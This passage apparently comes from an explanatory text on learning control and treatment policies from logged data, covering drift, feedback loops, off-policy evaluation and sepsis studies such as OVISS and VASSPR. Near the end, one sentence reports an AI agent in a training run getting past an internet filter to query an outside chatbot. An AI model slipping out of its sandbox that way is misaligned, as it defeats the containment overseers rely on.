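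The timing of the simulated clinician's actions did not depend on the patient's condition, whereas a real nurse responds faster to a worse reading. The simulated patients also had far fewer measurements than real ones. Frost and colleagues acknowledge that both differences could have exaggerated the damage, but the reversed pairs came from real patients.

Shorter windows help only partly. Sun and Tang compared windows of one, two, four and eight hours on the same sepsis patients. One- and two-hour windows gave the best and most stable policies overall, but only when training used a fixed estimate of the doctors' behaviour. Sun and Tang tested the policies only on past records, the kind of test that failed in the insulin simulation. In that simulation, even ten-minute steps did worse than the original timing. Splitting one two-hour decision into 12 ten-minute ones trains an algorithm as if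 it could correct itself along the way, when in fact it can't.

The alternative is to keep the actual times and let each decision last as long as it really did. The training target then becomes

target = r + γ^Δt · V(s′)

where Δt is the number of time steps until the next decision and r is the discounted reward collected in between. At γ = 0.99 per ten minutes, a decision held for two hours discounts the future by 0.99¹², or 0.89. Frost and colleagues used this method for the original records. Of the 50 studies they reviewed, only one had modelled irregular decision times explicitly.

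### Missing outcomes and the wrong target

Whether a result is recorded can depend on an earlier decision. A hospital has a blood-culture result only if a doctor ordered the culture. When operators disconnect an overheating transformer or a safety driver takes the wheel, nobody finds out whether the transformer would have failed or the car would have crashed.

Suppose doctors test the 100 sickest-looking patients out of 1,000 and find 30 infections, but miss 18 among the 900 they did not test. The true rate is 4.8%. An algorithm trained only on tested patients learns a rate of 30%, which is far too high for the rest. If it instead counts a missing test as a negative result, it learns that patients who look well are never infected. A policy that orders tests on this basis will keep missing the same 18 people, and its records will seem to confirm its decisions because those infections are recorded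 as negatives.

The definition of an outcome can have a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues measured death in hospital within 14 days, so their main analysis counted patients discharged to a hospice as alive. They repeated the analysis with those patients counted as deaths. Without such a check, a policy that sent dying patients elsewhere could appear to have saved them.

Even when the log records an outcome for everyone, it may be the wrong outcome to predict. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted future health costs as a stand-in for future health needs. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, Black patients received lower scores and were sicker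 than white patients with the same score.

Suppose a health system spends $1,000 per unit of illness on one group and $700 on another, and offers extra help to anyone whose predicted costs reach $7,000. People in the better-funded group qualify at seven units of illness, and people in the other group at ten. The cost predictions can be perfectly accurate for both groups, so testing them against actual costs would not reveal the bias. A bigger log would make the predictions more precise but would not remove the bias.

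A controller's reward can fail in the same way. If engineers reward a low repair bill, the controller will favour machines whose faults nobody inspects. The usual remedy is to choose a target closer to what people care about, such as measured illness or wear, even if fewer records contain it.

### How a correct record goes out of date

A log can be accurate on the day somebody records it and wrong a few years later. The chance of finding a particular line in it is a product of three terms:

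p(s) · b(a|s) · p(r, s′ | s, a)

The probability of a record is p(s) π(a | s) p(r, s′ | s, a), where p(s) is how often the situation arises, π(a | s) is how the old policy responded, and p(r, s′ | s, a) is what the system did afterwards. A hotter summer changes p(s). The old records are still accurate, although there may be too few from hot days. Wear on a pump changes p(r, s′ | s, a). The old records then describe the pump before it wore, and adding more of them makes an algorithm more confident in a wrong answer.

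The accuracy of the measurements can change too. If a temperature sensor drifts until it reads half a degree low, a controller that holds the reading at 7°C is holding the water at 7.5°C. Once a technician recalibrates the sensor, the same reading means the water is at 7°C. A training set that includes data from before and after the recalibration therefore contains identical readings for different water temperatures.

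Power grids are changing in a way that affects their physics. Conventional generators have heavy rotating parts that slow any change in frequency. Solar panels, batteries and most modern wind turbines connect through electronic inverters, which don't provide this inertia unless engineers design them to imitate it. Just after a sudden loss of power ΔP, the frequency falls at a rate of about

ΔP · f₀ / (2 · H · S)

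where f₀ is the normal frequency, S is the capacity of the connected generators and H is their average inertia in seconds. On a 50-hertz grid with 25,000 MW connected and H = 5, losing 1,000 MW makes the frequency fall by 0.2 hertz per second. If inverters replace half the inertia, the same loss makes it fall by 0.4. A controller trained on the older grid would expect to have twice as long to respond.

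In medicine, treatment standards change. The multi-hospital database that Zhang and colleagues used covers 2014 and 2015, but the sepsis guideline that supplied their main dose threshold dates from 2021. A policy trained on that database would learn from doctors who followed older advice.

### A risk score for five million veterans

The best measurements of how models age come from systems that predict risk. They apply indirectly to controllers, whose value estimates are also predictions from old data. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, followed a score that the US Veterans Health Administration calculates for more than five million people to predict who will die or enter hospital within 90 days. The agency trained it on data from 2016 and began using it in January 2019.

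The team applied the original formula to every year's patients and compared the predictions made in December 2016 with those made in December 2020. Among veterans in the top 10% of scores, the share who later died or entered hospital fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. The later year had about 18,300 more false alarms. Nearly all of the change came with the pandemic, and the team found no significant drift between 2016 and 2018.

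It would be easy to read this as a model that had forgotten how to recognise sick people. The published figures suggest something else. The share of flagged patients who have the event is

share = h·p / (h·p + f·(1 − p))

where h is the fraction of real cases that the score flags, f is the fraction of other people it flags, and p is how common the event is. In 2016, h was 48% and f was 8.5%. Between the two periods p fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. If h and f had stayed exactly the same, that fall alone would have taken the share to about 15%, which is most of the way to 14.3%.

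The score always flags the top tenth, so when fewer people die or enter hospital, more of those it flags must be false alarms. Its overall ability to rank patients stayed stable. Quarantine may also have kept sick people away from hospital, which would have made the measured outcome a poorer guide to illness. Kolla and colleagues list reduced hospitalisation as one possible cause of such changes. Some of the decline may therefore come from changes in the measured outcome.

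In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) found a different pattern in four deployed systems after tracking them for 18 to 24 months at one large healthcare organisation, with no changes to the models. One measure was AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the event than to a random patient who doesn't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

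| System | AUROC at validation | AUROC after six months in use | Calibration slope at validation | Calibration slope after six months in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in clinics | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Outcomes from scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

A calibration slope of 1 means the predicted risks are spread correctly. At 0.69, when the sepsis model rates one patient's odds as four times another's, the real odds are only about 4^0.69 = 2.6 times as high. Calibration usually worsened before ranking did. In the first six months, the sepsis model's slope dropped to 0.86, while its AUROC, which measures ranking, fell only from 0.80 to 0.79. A doctor who treated everyone above a fixed risk would have treated the wrong number of people even though the AUROC had barely changed.

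The loss of calibration was much more closely associated with missing and late inputs than with changes in the patients' age or sex. More vital signs and laboratory results were unavailable when the models made their predictions. This problem can also affect a controller whose training log lists each result under the time the blood sample was taken, because on the ward the result arrives later. The study has a single author, does not name the systems and can show only associations, so it is better evidence that models decay than of why they do.

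Models trained on old records can still perform well. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* trained separate models on each year of Hong Kong hospital data from 2008 to 2017 and tested them all on patients from 2018. The 2008 model had an AUROC of 0.852, compared with 0.878 for the 2017 model. The best model, at 0.881, used data from 2013. At least in ranking patients, the loss from using ten-year-old data was smaller than the sepsis system's loss in its first two years. The physical signs of approaching death probably change more slowly than hospital record-keeping does.

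### When a policy produces its own records

Once a learned policy is in use, its actions determine what data go into the next log. If engineers retrain the policy on that log, an early mistake can perpetuate itself.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) analyses software that sends police to the districts with the most recorded crime, where they then record the crime they find. Suppose two districts have the same crime rate, but one has 60 incidents on file and the other has 40. If the software assigns patrols in proportion to these records, the first district gets 60% of the patrols and about 60% of the new records, so on average the imbalance persists.

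A small real difference makes things worse. If a patrol finds a crime on 11% of visits to the first district and 10% of visits to the other, the first supplies

0.6 × 0.11 / (0.6 × 0.11 + 0.4 × 0.10) = 62%

of the next records. It then gets more patrols, which produce a still larger share. In the long run nearly all the police go to one district, although its crime rate is only a tenth higher.

Analysts can break this loop by dividing each new incident by the probability that a patrol went to that district. The same weighting corrected the estimate of the drug's effect in the first example. Ensign and colleagues proposed a correction of this kind, which works only while both districts receive some patrols.

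Controllers can get stuck in the same way. If two unusual days make high flow look bad, a cooling controller that always picks the setting with the higher estimate will stop using high flow. Its log still grows by 288 lines a day, but none of them can correct the error because none cover high flow. Occasional exploratory actions, like those in the chiller trial of Luo and colleagues, can supply the missing data.

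Predictions can also change the outcome itself. Suppose that certain patients have a 40% risk of dying under ordinary care. A new model reports the risk, and doctors give more attention to patients with higher scores, so that

actual risk = 40% − 0.5 × predicted risk

The first model predicts that 40% of patients will die, so the doctors give more care and only 20% die. After retraining on these results, the model predicts 20%, so the doctors give less care and 30% die. With further retraining, the predictions move to 30%, 25% and 27.5%, and eventually settle near 26.7%. If each one-point rise in predicted risk led to care that cut the death rate by more than one point, the swings would grow until something else limited them.

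*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) named this problem and gave general conditions under which repeated retraining stabilizes. Roughly, outcomes must not be too sensitive to the predictions. Even a stable prediction can be unsafe for some uses. The 26.7% is an accurate forecast for patients whose doctors see the score and act on it, but a manager who used it to decide which patients could do without the extra care would be wrong by 13 points.

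Reinforcement learning can partly address this problem because it estimates the value of taking a particular action in a particular state. If the log records the extra care, an algorithm can estimate the risk with and without that care separately. This stops working once every high-scoring patient receives the care, because the log then gains no new examples of what happens to them without it.

### Detecting the problem and retraining

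Comparing predictions with outcomes is the surest way to tell that a model is outdated, but outcomes may arrive late. In the systems Kopanitsa studied, confirming a sepsis case took three to 14 days and confirming a diagnosis took two to eight weeks. Staff can count missing or delayed inputs immediately, and in that study these counts rose before or as the predictions got worse. The counts are useful as a warning, but they would not reveal a faulty sensor that reports plausible numbers on time.

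Retraining helps when the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed and the new records are sound. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* trained a model on emergency-department data from 2016 and 2017, then simulated its use over the next six years. Without retraining, the model averaged an AUROC of 0.875. Retraining every six months raised this to 0.893, and retraining every three months gave no further gain (0.892).

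A simpler repair is *recalibration*, which rescales a model's outputs without changing the rest of the model. Kolla and colleagues recommend it for small, frequent shifts and full retraining for large, lasting ones. But standard rescaling keeps patients in the same order, so it would not change who is in the top tenth of the veterans' scores. If fewer people are going to hospital, the agency could flag fewer people instead.

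Engineers who retrain also have to decide how much of the old log to keep. Suppose that the effect of a pump setting changes by δ each month, and that each month supplies n relevant records with random error σ. Averaging over the last w months gives an estimate that is out of date by δw/2 on average, with a variance of σ²/(nw). The expected squared error is

(δw/2)² + σ²/(nw)

which is smallest when w³ = 2σ²/(nδ²). With δ = 0.5, σ = 10 and n = 100, the best window is two months, with a typical error of about 0.9. Keeping a full year raises it to 3.0, almost all of it from outdated records. Keeping only one month gives 1.0, because there are too few records to average out the noise.

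For most of the year, the same two-month window would contain no summer data. By June the controller would have lost everything it had learned about heat waves, and about any rare fault from the previous autumn. Engineers can keep old records of rare events and give them less weight, but they then need some reason to believe that the equipment still behaves the same way during such events.

Retraining on fresh records does not correct for a hidden cause, events recorded in the wrong order or a target that measures the wrong thing, because the fresh records have the same defect. Fixing these defects requires adding the missing measurement, correcting the timing or changing the target. For example, if every patient with a high score now gets extra care, the records do not show how these patients would fare without it. A hospital could find out by withholding the score for a few randomly chosen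 patients, but it would need the same approval and consent as for any other experiment on patients.

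## Judging a policy before it is used

Someone has to estimate how well a learned policy would work before a hospital gives it to doctors, or even asks an ethics committee to approve a trial. Often the only evidence is a log of other people's decisions. Estimating a new policy's performance from such a log is called *off-policy evaluation*. A failure in training harms nobody, but a wrong evaluation may persuade people to use a bad policy.

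### Reweighting past histories

Suppose a hospital has records of n patients, each with a sequence of treatment decisions. Let Gᵢ be the total reward for patient i, such as 1 for a patient who survived and 0 for one who died. The average of the Gᵢ measures how well the doctors did. To estimate how well a new policy π would have done, analysts give more weight to the histories that π would have produced more often than the doctors did.

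Under π, the probability of a whole history is

p(s₀) · π(a₀|s₀) · p(s₁|s₀, a₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · p(s₂|s₁, a₁) · …

For the doctors, b replaces π. The other terms describe the patients and how they respond to treatment, which doesn't depend on who chose the dose. Nobody knows these terms, but they cancel when analysts divide the first probability by the second. What remains is the *importance weight*:

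ρᵢ = π(a₀|s₀)/b(a₀|s₀) × π(a₁|s₁)/b(a₁|s₁) × …

The estimated value of the new policy is then

V_IS = (1/n) · Σᵢ ρᵢGᵢ

Suppose a patient received two doses that the new policy would certainly have chosen. If doctors give the first dose to 50% of such patients and the second to 25%, the patient's weight is 1/(0.5 × 0.25) = 8, so this patient counts as eight patients. A patient who received any dose that the policy would never give has a weight of zero.

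The same weighting corrected the death rates for the infection drug, where there was only one decision, and it needs the same conditions here. The probabilities used for the doctors' choices must be right, the doctors must have had some chance of choosing any action the new policy might choose, and the log must contain every factor that influenced both treatment and outcome. If these conditions hold, the estimate is correct on average over many possible logs, but it can be far from the truth for any one log.

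### Ten useful patients out of ten thousand

Suppose doctors are equally likely to choose either of two options at each of ten decisions, while the new policy has one fixed choice in each state. The probability that a patient's history matches the policy at all ten decisions is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Out of 10,000 patients, about ten match, and the other 9,990 or so have a weight of zero.

If 40% of patients would die under the new policy, an estimate of that rate from a sample of ten has a 95% margin of error of about plus or minus 30 percentage points. When treatment involves 20 decisions, about one patient history in a million matches the new policy on all of them, so records from 10,000 patients would probably contain no matches.

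Evaluation is much easier for a policy close to current practice. If doctors already choose the policy's action 90% of the time at each of the ten decisions, 35% of histories match, or about 3,500 patients. The policies that depart most from what doctors do are therefore the hardest to check, and they may also offer the largest potential improvements.

The formula can also give impossible answers. If 14 patients happen to match and all of them survive, the estimated survival rate is 14 × 1,024/10,000, or 143%. *Weighted importance sampling* avoids this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

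V_WIS = Σᵢ ρᵢGᵢ / Σᵢ ρᵢ

The weighted estimate is 100% in the example. It always stays within the range of the recorded outcomes and usually varies less from one log to another, but it has some bias, which shrinks as the log grows. If only one patient matches, the estimate is that patient's outcome.

Analysts can measure how much evidence remains after weighting with the *effective sample size*:

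n_eff = (Σᵢ ρᵢ)² / Σᵢ ρᵢ²

The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted patients who would give an estimate of the same precision. If ten of 10,000 patients have equal weights and the rest have a weight of zero, it is ten. If one patient has a weight of 100 and 99 others have a weight of 1, it is about four, because the first patient dominates the result.

A large effective sample size can still be misleading. Suppose the new policy gives a drug to 90% of patients, but doctors give it to one in a thousand. A log of 500 patients has about a 60% chance of containing nobody who received the drug. Every patient in such a log has the same weight, about 0.1, so the effective sample size is 500, even though the log contains no evidence about the policy's usual treatment. Checking the average weight would reveal the problem, because it is about 0.1 when it should be close to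 1.

In a hospital, analysts also have to estimate how likely doctors were to choose each treatment, and small errors multiply over successive decisions. If the true probability is 0.50 at each of ten decisions and the estimate is 0.45, the importance weight is 2.9 times too large. Weighted importance sampling cancels an error that changes every patient's importance weight by the same factor, but the estimates may be less accurate for some patients than for others.

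### Filling the gaps with a model

Another approach estimates the value of each action and uses every line of the log, including those from patients whose treatment did not match. It works like fitted Q iteration, with one change to the target:

target = r + γ · Σₐ π(a|s′) · Q(s′, a)

Fitted Q iteration uses the best predicted value in the next state, whereas *fitted Q evaluation* averages the predicted values of the actions the new policy would take there. After the last pass, analysts average the values of the policy's first actions over the patients' starting states.

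These estimates vary much less than those from importance weighting, but the model has to extrapolate where the log lacks the actions the policy would take. Taking an average instead of a maximum removes one source of overestimation. The same problem returns if a team trains many policies and picks the one with the highest estimate, so the team needs fresh records to evaluate the chosen policy fairly.

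The *doubly robust* estimate starts from the model's answer and uses weighted records to correct it. For a single decision, it is

V_DR = (1/n) · Σᵢ [V̂(sᵢ) + ρᵢ · (rᵢ − Q̂(sᵢ, aᵢ))]

where Q̂ is the model's value for the recorded action and V̂ is its average value for the new policy's actions. Suppose the model predicts that 70% of patients would survive on a drug, but the true figure is 60%. Doctors gave the drug to a random half of the patients, so each treated patient has a weight of 2. The treated patients did 10 points worse than predicted, and the correction is ½ × 2 × (−10) = −10 points, which brings the estimate to 60%.

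If the model is right but the weights are wrong, the prediction errors average out to zero, so the correction adds only noise. The estimate therefore works with a large enough log if either part is correct, which explains its name. For a sequence of decisions, the sum gains a correction at each step:

V_DR = (1/n) · Σᵢ [V̂(s₀) + Σₜ γᵗ · ρ₀:ₜ · (rₜ + γV̂(sₜ₊₁) − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ))]

Here ρ₀:ₜ is the product of the ratios up to decision t, so long sequences still produce extreme weights.

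The method can't make up for patients or causes that are missing from the data. Zhang and colleagues used the one-decision version to compare blood-pressure drugs. In the multi-hospital database, only 90 of the patients they analysed had received early vasopressin added to norepinephrine, without epinephrine. The estimated effect on deaths was +6 points, with an interval from −30 to +25.

### A lower bound on performance

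A manager who has to choose between an old policy and a new one may care less about the best estimate than about how bad the new policy could plausibly be. If every weighted outcome ρᵢGᵢ lies between 0 and B, an inequality due to Hoeffding gives a limit that the true value exceeds with probability at least 1 − δ:

L = V_IS − B · √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

Without weighting, B is 1 for survival, and 10,000 patients give a margin of about 1.2 percentage points at 95% confidence. In the example with ten even choices, B is 1,024 and the margin is 1,250 points with the same number of patients. This bound is useless because a survival rate can't be below zero. Reducing the margin to five points would take over 600 million patients.

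Thomas and colleagues (2015) found a tighter bound by capping the largest weighted outcomes at a threshold. If no outcome is negative, capping cannot raise the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the policy's true value. This bound is tighter because the capped data have a much smaller range. A manager can then require the bound to exceed the old policy's performance before adopting the new one. With ten matching patients, the bound will still be low. The 95% confidence level also accounts only for chance, so a hidden cause can put the true value below the bound however large the log is.

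### The AI Clinician

Sepsis became the main medical test case for these methods after Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician in 2018. The system learned from intensive-care records to recommend doses of intravenous fluids and blood-pressure drugs. The developers reported that its treatments had, on average, a higher estimated value than the doctors', and that mortality was lowest when the doctors' doses matched its recommendations.

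A harmful rule can produce the second finding, even though that finding sounds like a direct test. In the invented hospital, the drug prevented deaths, but doctors gave it mostly to the sickest patients. Among patients whose care matched the rule "never give the drug", 18% died, compared with 33.6% of the others. The rule looks good because doctors followed it mainly for mild cases.

Jeter and colleagues soon published a critique questioning whether the treatments the AI Clinician recommended for individual patients made clinical sense. An average over thousands of patients can hide recommendations that an intensive-care doctor would reject at once.

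In 2019 Gottesman and colleagues published guidelines for reinforcement learning in health care. They asked whether the algorithm had access to the information that influenced the doctors' decisions, how many patients really supported the evaluation, and whether the policy would behave sensibly with future patients. The effective sample size helps answer the second question, but answering the others requires people who know how doctors treat the disease.

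In a 2022 safety study, Festor and colleagues, who included some of the AI Clinician's developers, worked with clinicians to define hazardous decisions in treating sepsis. They then counted how often the system and the doctors made such decisions in past cases. The system made fewer in most of the situations they defined, and the team retrained it with a reward that discouraged them. This kind of check can find known dangers even when the estimate of overall survival is unreliable, but it can't find dangers that nobody thought to list.

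### OVISS and the timing of vasopressin

Doctors often add vasopressin if norepinephrine alone doesn't control septic shock, but they disagree about when to start it. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), trained a policy that decided every hour whether to start vasopressin. This was a narrower task than the AI Clinician's.

The team trained the policy on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals. They tested it on another 628 patients from those hospitals and on 10,217 patients from 227 other American hospitals. In the second test group, the policy recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, while doctors had given it to 31%. It would also have started the drug when patients were less ill, at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute (µg/kg/min) instead of 0.37.

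Weighted importance sampling estimated the policy's advantage at 31 reward points, with a 95% interval from 15 to 52. But in the 628 patients from the original hospitals, the estimated advantage was 15 points, with an interval from −48 to 129. Clinicians started vasopressin in 2,362 of the patients for whom the policy also advised it, but they started it in the advised hour in only 338 (14%). The policy advised vasopressin for 8,884 patients at the other hospitals, so at most about 4% of them received it in the advised hour.

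Reward points are also hard to translate into benefit for patients. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review for intensive-care clinicians, lists +1 for each hour survived, −20 for death, and bonuses of one to three points for improvements such as less organ failure or lower lactate, a chemical that builds up in the blood during shock. Counting only the points for survival and death, a patient who leaves intensive care after 24 hours scores the same as one who dies there after 44. The policy also discounted rewards by 1% an hour. With that discount, a patient who died after five days would score about 64 on the same two terms, and one who recovered after one day about 21.

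Murray and colleagues likewise warn that repeated small rewards could outweigh the penalty for death. They suggest repeating the analysis with a penalty too large for anything else to outweigh.

The result that drew the most attention used a different method. For each hour, the team compared patients whose treatment matched the policy to those whose treatment did not, adjusting for recorded differences. Matching the policy was associated with lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91).

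Checking agreement hour by hour uses far more of the data than matching whole histories, but it doesn't estimate what would happen if doctors followed the policy throughout. The adjustment relies on weights, which can become extreme when the policy and the doctors rarely agree. The team cut off the largest weights, and The Bottom Line notes that this adds bias and that readers need to know how many weights it affected. The review also calls for evidence that the model of the doctors' behaviour was accurate.

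A small study illustrates why lower mortality among patients whose treatment matched a rule is weak evidence for that rule. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) examined 155 patients at one hospital whose protocol called for vasopressin once the norepinephrine dose reached 0.25 µg/kg/min, and not before. Mortality was 30.6% when doctors followed the protocol and 52.6% when they did not. The difference remained after adjustment, although the study could not rule out confounding. Yet at least half of the vasopressin starts that OVISS advised would have been too early under this protocol.

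### Testing how fragile the result is

Kalimouttou and colleagues tried to measure how easily a hidden factor could explain their result. Because death is common in septic shock, the square root of the odds ratio is a better approximation to the ratio of death rates. Turning it upside down, so that it exceeds 1, gives √(1/0.81) = 1.11, and the E-value is

1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11) ≈ 1.46

A hidden factor could account for the whole association if it was 1.46 times as common when care departed from the policy and multiplied the risk of death by 1.46. For the weaker end of the interval, an odds ratio of 0.91, both figures fall to about 1.27. The records left out how promptly the infection was controlled, which could be part of such a factor. Kalimouttou and colleagues suggest that early vasopressin may be a sign of more vigilant care, which could save lives in other ways.

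They also looked for associations that should not exist. For example, they tested whether agreement with the policy predicted death in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered hour, and found no significant association. This is a good way to catch some errors of analysis, but it could miss confounding by severity of illness, which matters most here, because sicker patients are more likely to die in odd and even hours alike.

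Changing the analysis had more effect. The benefit was no longer statistically significant when the team used two-hour steps or gave the parts of the reward equal weight. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 moved the odds ratio to 0.91, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.11. Some of these changes may have made the policy worse, since equal weights reduce the importance of death. But a hospital cannot be sure which reward or time step is right, so a benefit that depends on them deserves less confidence.

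Comparing a complicated policy with simple rules can show whether the complexity improves results. The team compared OVISS with three rules, one of which started vasopressin when norepinephrine exceeded 0.7 µg/kg/min. All three did worse than the doctors. Murray and colleagues object that these rules start vasopressin much too late to be useful comparisons. They propose starting it at a norepinephrine dose of 0.25 µg/kg/min, at a lactate level above 2 instead of 4, or six hours after the start of shock. If one of these simple rules had performed as well as OVISS, hospitals would have little reason to use a learned policy, which is harder to check and maintain.

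Expert review is useful at this stage too. In the chiller trial, engineers used their knowledge to identify models that had small prediction errors but ignored the effects of the controls. Clinicians can examine cases where a policy differs most from the doctors, or where it changes its advice after a tiny change in one measurement. The Bottom Line raised the concern that the OVISS algorithm could choose actions that nobody had taken in a given state, without penalty. Reviewers should not reject every unfamiliar recommendation, because that would leave only policies that copy current practice.

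Kalimouttou and colleagues also found that time since the start of shock, the severity of organ failure, the norepinephrine dose and lactate influenced the policy most. Clinicians would recognise all four as relevant, but a policy can use relevant inputs and still start a drug at the wrong time.

### Earlier randomised trials

Results for vasopressin in randomised trials are less favourable than the odds ratio of 0.81 in OVISS. Murray and colleagues cite a pooled analysis that found a relative risk of death of 0.95 with vasopressin and similar drugs, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04. If 33% of patients would otherwise die, a relative risk of 0.95 would lower that to about 31%, but the interval is also consistent with no benefit. The OVISS odds ratio would lower it to 28.5%, if it applied to the whole course of treatment.

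VASST, one of the main trials, was a double-blind trial that compared low-dose vasopressin with norepinephrine at 27 centres in Canada, Australia and the United States (Critical Care Reviews). The trial found no clear reduction in deaths overall. Patients with less severe shock seemed to benefit more, which would fit the early starts in OVISS, but the evidence that the benefit differed by severity was weak.

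Those trials mostly tested whether vasopressin helps, not when doctors should add it. OVISS could therefore have found a benefit of good timing that the trials missed. Kalimouttou and colleagues did not claim to have proved this, and wrote that confounding might have obscured the true effects and that bedside use would require randomised trials.

### What VASSPR tested

A trial of when to start vasopressin, VASSPR, was already under way when OVISS appeared in March 2025. Peltan, Groat and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic*. At 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho, the trial compared recommending vasopressin once the dose of other blood-pressure drugs reached the equivalent of 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine with recommending it only once that dose reached 0.4.

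A random draw decided which strategy each hospital used first, and the hospital then switched every month. This prevented doctors from choosing a strategy because a particular patient looked worse. Patients stayed in their original group even if the hospital switched during their stay. Both thresholds lay within ordinary practice, and doctors could depart from them for individual patients.

The trial ran from February 2024 to July 2025 and has now reported. According to HealthDay's *Initiating Vasopressin at Lower Threshold Does Not Reduce Septic Shock Mortality* (2026), the results appeared on 14 October 2026 and covered 3,959 patients. They can be set beside those of OVISS:

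| Strategy | Patients who received or would receive vasopressin | Median dose before vasopressin, µg/kg/min | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| OVISS policy | 87% | 0.20 | Not observed |
| Doctors in the OVISS records | 31% | 0.37 | 41% in hospital |
| VASSPR, lower threshold | 68.0% | 0.14 | 31.8% within 28 days |
| VASSPR, higher threshold | 42.7% | 0.34 | 33.0% within 28 days |

The VASSPR figures for vasopressin use cover only the patients whom the choice of strategy was more likely to affect, while the death rates cover all patients, including some whose treatment would have been the same under either strategy.

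The death rate was 1.2 percentage points lower with the lower threshold, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the groups were about equal in size, a rough calculation that ignores the grouping of patients by hospital gives a 95% interval from 4.1 points fewer deaths to 1.7 points more. This just excludes the 4.5-point fall implied by an odds ratio of 0.81, but is consistent with a smaller benefit. A trial would need around 48,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1.2 points.

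Europa Press' *Sepsis* reports slightly more cases of cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood, in the lower-threshold group. The investigators found no meaningful effect of this difference on patients' recovery. Peltan, who led the trial, concluded that doctors could safely wait to see whether a patient got worse before adding vasopressin. The rough interval is compatible with that advice but doesn't prove that the two strategies are equally good.

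VASSPR can test one part of the OVISS claim, that starting vasopressin at lower doses of other drugs, and therefore in more patients, reduces deaths on average. The difference in those doses was similar to that between the OVISS policy and the doctors. The difference in the share of patients given vasopressin was smaller, at 25 percentage points compared with 56, which would have diluted any benefit of giving the drug to more people.

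The VASSPR trial did not test the OVISS policy. It used a threshold based on the dose of one drug, while OVISS also took account of time, organ failure and lactate. Early vasopressin could help some patients and harm others, with little effect on the average, and a policy that distinguished between them might still save lives. But OVISS recommended vasopressin for nearly nine patients in ten, so the lack of a clear average benefit in the trial is stronger evidence against it than it would be against a policy that selected a small group.

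### What an evaluation can justify

A poor result from past records can be enough to reject a policy. A hospital can turn down a system without a trial if the system recommends a known lethal dose, or does worse than a simple rule in several reasonable analyses. The hospital may reject a good policy by mistake and lose its benefits, but these checks don't require any patient to receive the policy's treatment.

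A good result justifies gathering better evidence. The hospital can run the policy in shadow mode, recording its recommendations without acting on them, or seek approval for a randomised trial. The estimate also helps to plan the trial. If the estimate from OVISS were that deaths might fall from 33% to 28.5%, an individually randomised trial would need about 3,300 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Bottom Line favoured a real-world test of such a policy, with a person checking for dangerous decisions. Murray and colleagues compare studies of this kind to the last stage of drug testing before approval.

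Engineers can sometimes rely more heavily than hospitals on evaluation from records. If a controller chooses at random among a few permitted pump settings and records the probability of each choice, the importance weights are exact and no unrecorded reason influenced the choice. If the effects also wear off after two or three decisions, the weights stay small. A few months of such data can support a precise comparison of average energy use. A mistake about pumping costs is also easier to correct than one about a patient.

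Even there, an accurate estimate of average performance does not show that serious failures are rare. If the log contains 1,000 effective trials of the new policy with no failures, the 3/p rule rules out only failure rates above about one in 333.

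## Training in simulators instead of on the live system

A log contains little evidence about actions that the old policy never took, but a learner can try them in a simulator. For example, it can cut the flow of cooling water on the hottest day of the year, let the simulated servers overheat and start again immediately. Schoellig and colleagues credit high-quality simulated data and massively parallel computing with much of the recent progress of deep reinforcement learning in control. A training environment is harmless only if it is sealed off from real systems. In September 2026, according to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI reported that an agent in a training run had got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot.

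### Physics, records and mixtures of the two

A physics-based simulator works out each step from known laws. Jadhav and Liu (2026), in *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, built one for the water that cools Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The water flows through three parallel branches, and in each of them

T_out = T_in + Q / (m · c)

where Q is the heat from the computers, m is the water flow in kilograms per second and c is the heat capacity of water. This equation holds even at flow rates that nobody has tried. Engineers still need records to set the constants, such as how the water divides between the branches. Jadhav and Liu used 47,186 records from 2023, taken at ten-minute intervals, and the model's typical error in each branch was below 2.7% of the average value.

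When a system has no convenient equation, a simulator can be learned from data. Le, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Tropical Air Free-Cooled Data Center Control*, studied server rooms in the tropics that draw in outside air. Damp air can turn airborne contaminants into corrosive pastes, so the controller mixes in hot air from the servers to lower the relative humidity. The team fitted two neural networks to predict the temperature and humidity of the air supply and two more to predict power use. They then trained a control policy on these models because live trial and error could have overheated the servers. Their data were unusually good because they had a test site with eight server racks, where they could set the temperature anywhere from 20°C to 37°C and vary the servers' workload, which no operator of a working data centre would allow.

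A simulator fitted to ordinary records has the same gaps as the records, and the same distortions from hidden causes.

Mixtures try to get speed from fitted models and reliability from physics. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, describe a common way to train them:

training error = error on the records + λ · violation of physical laws

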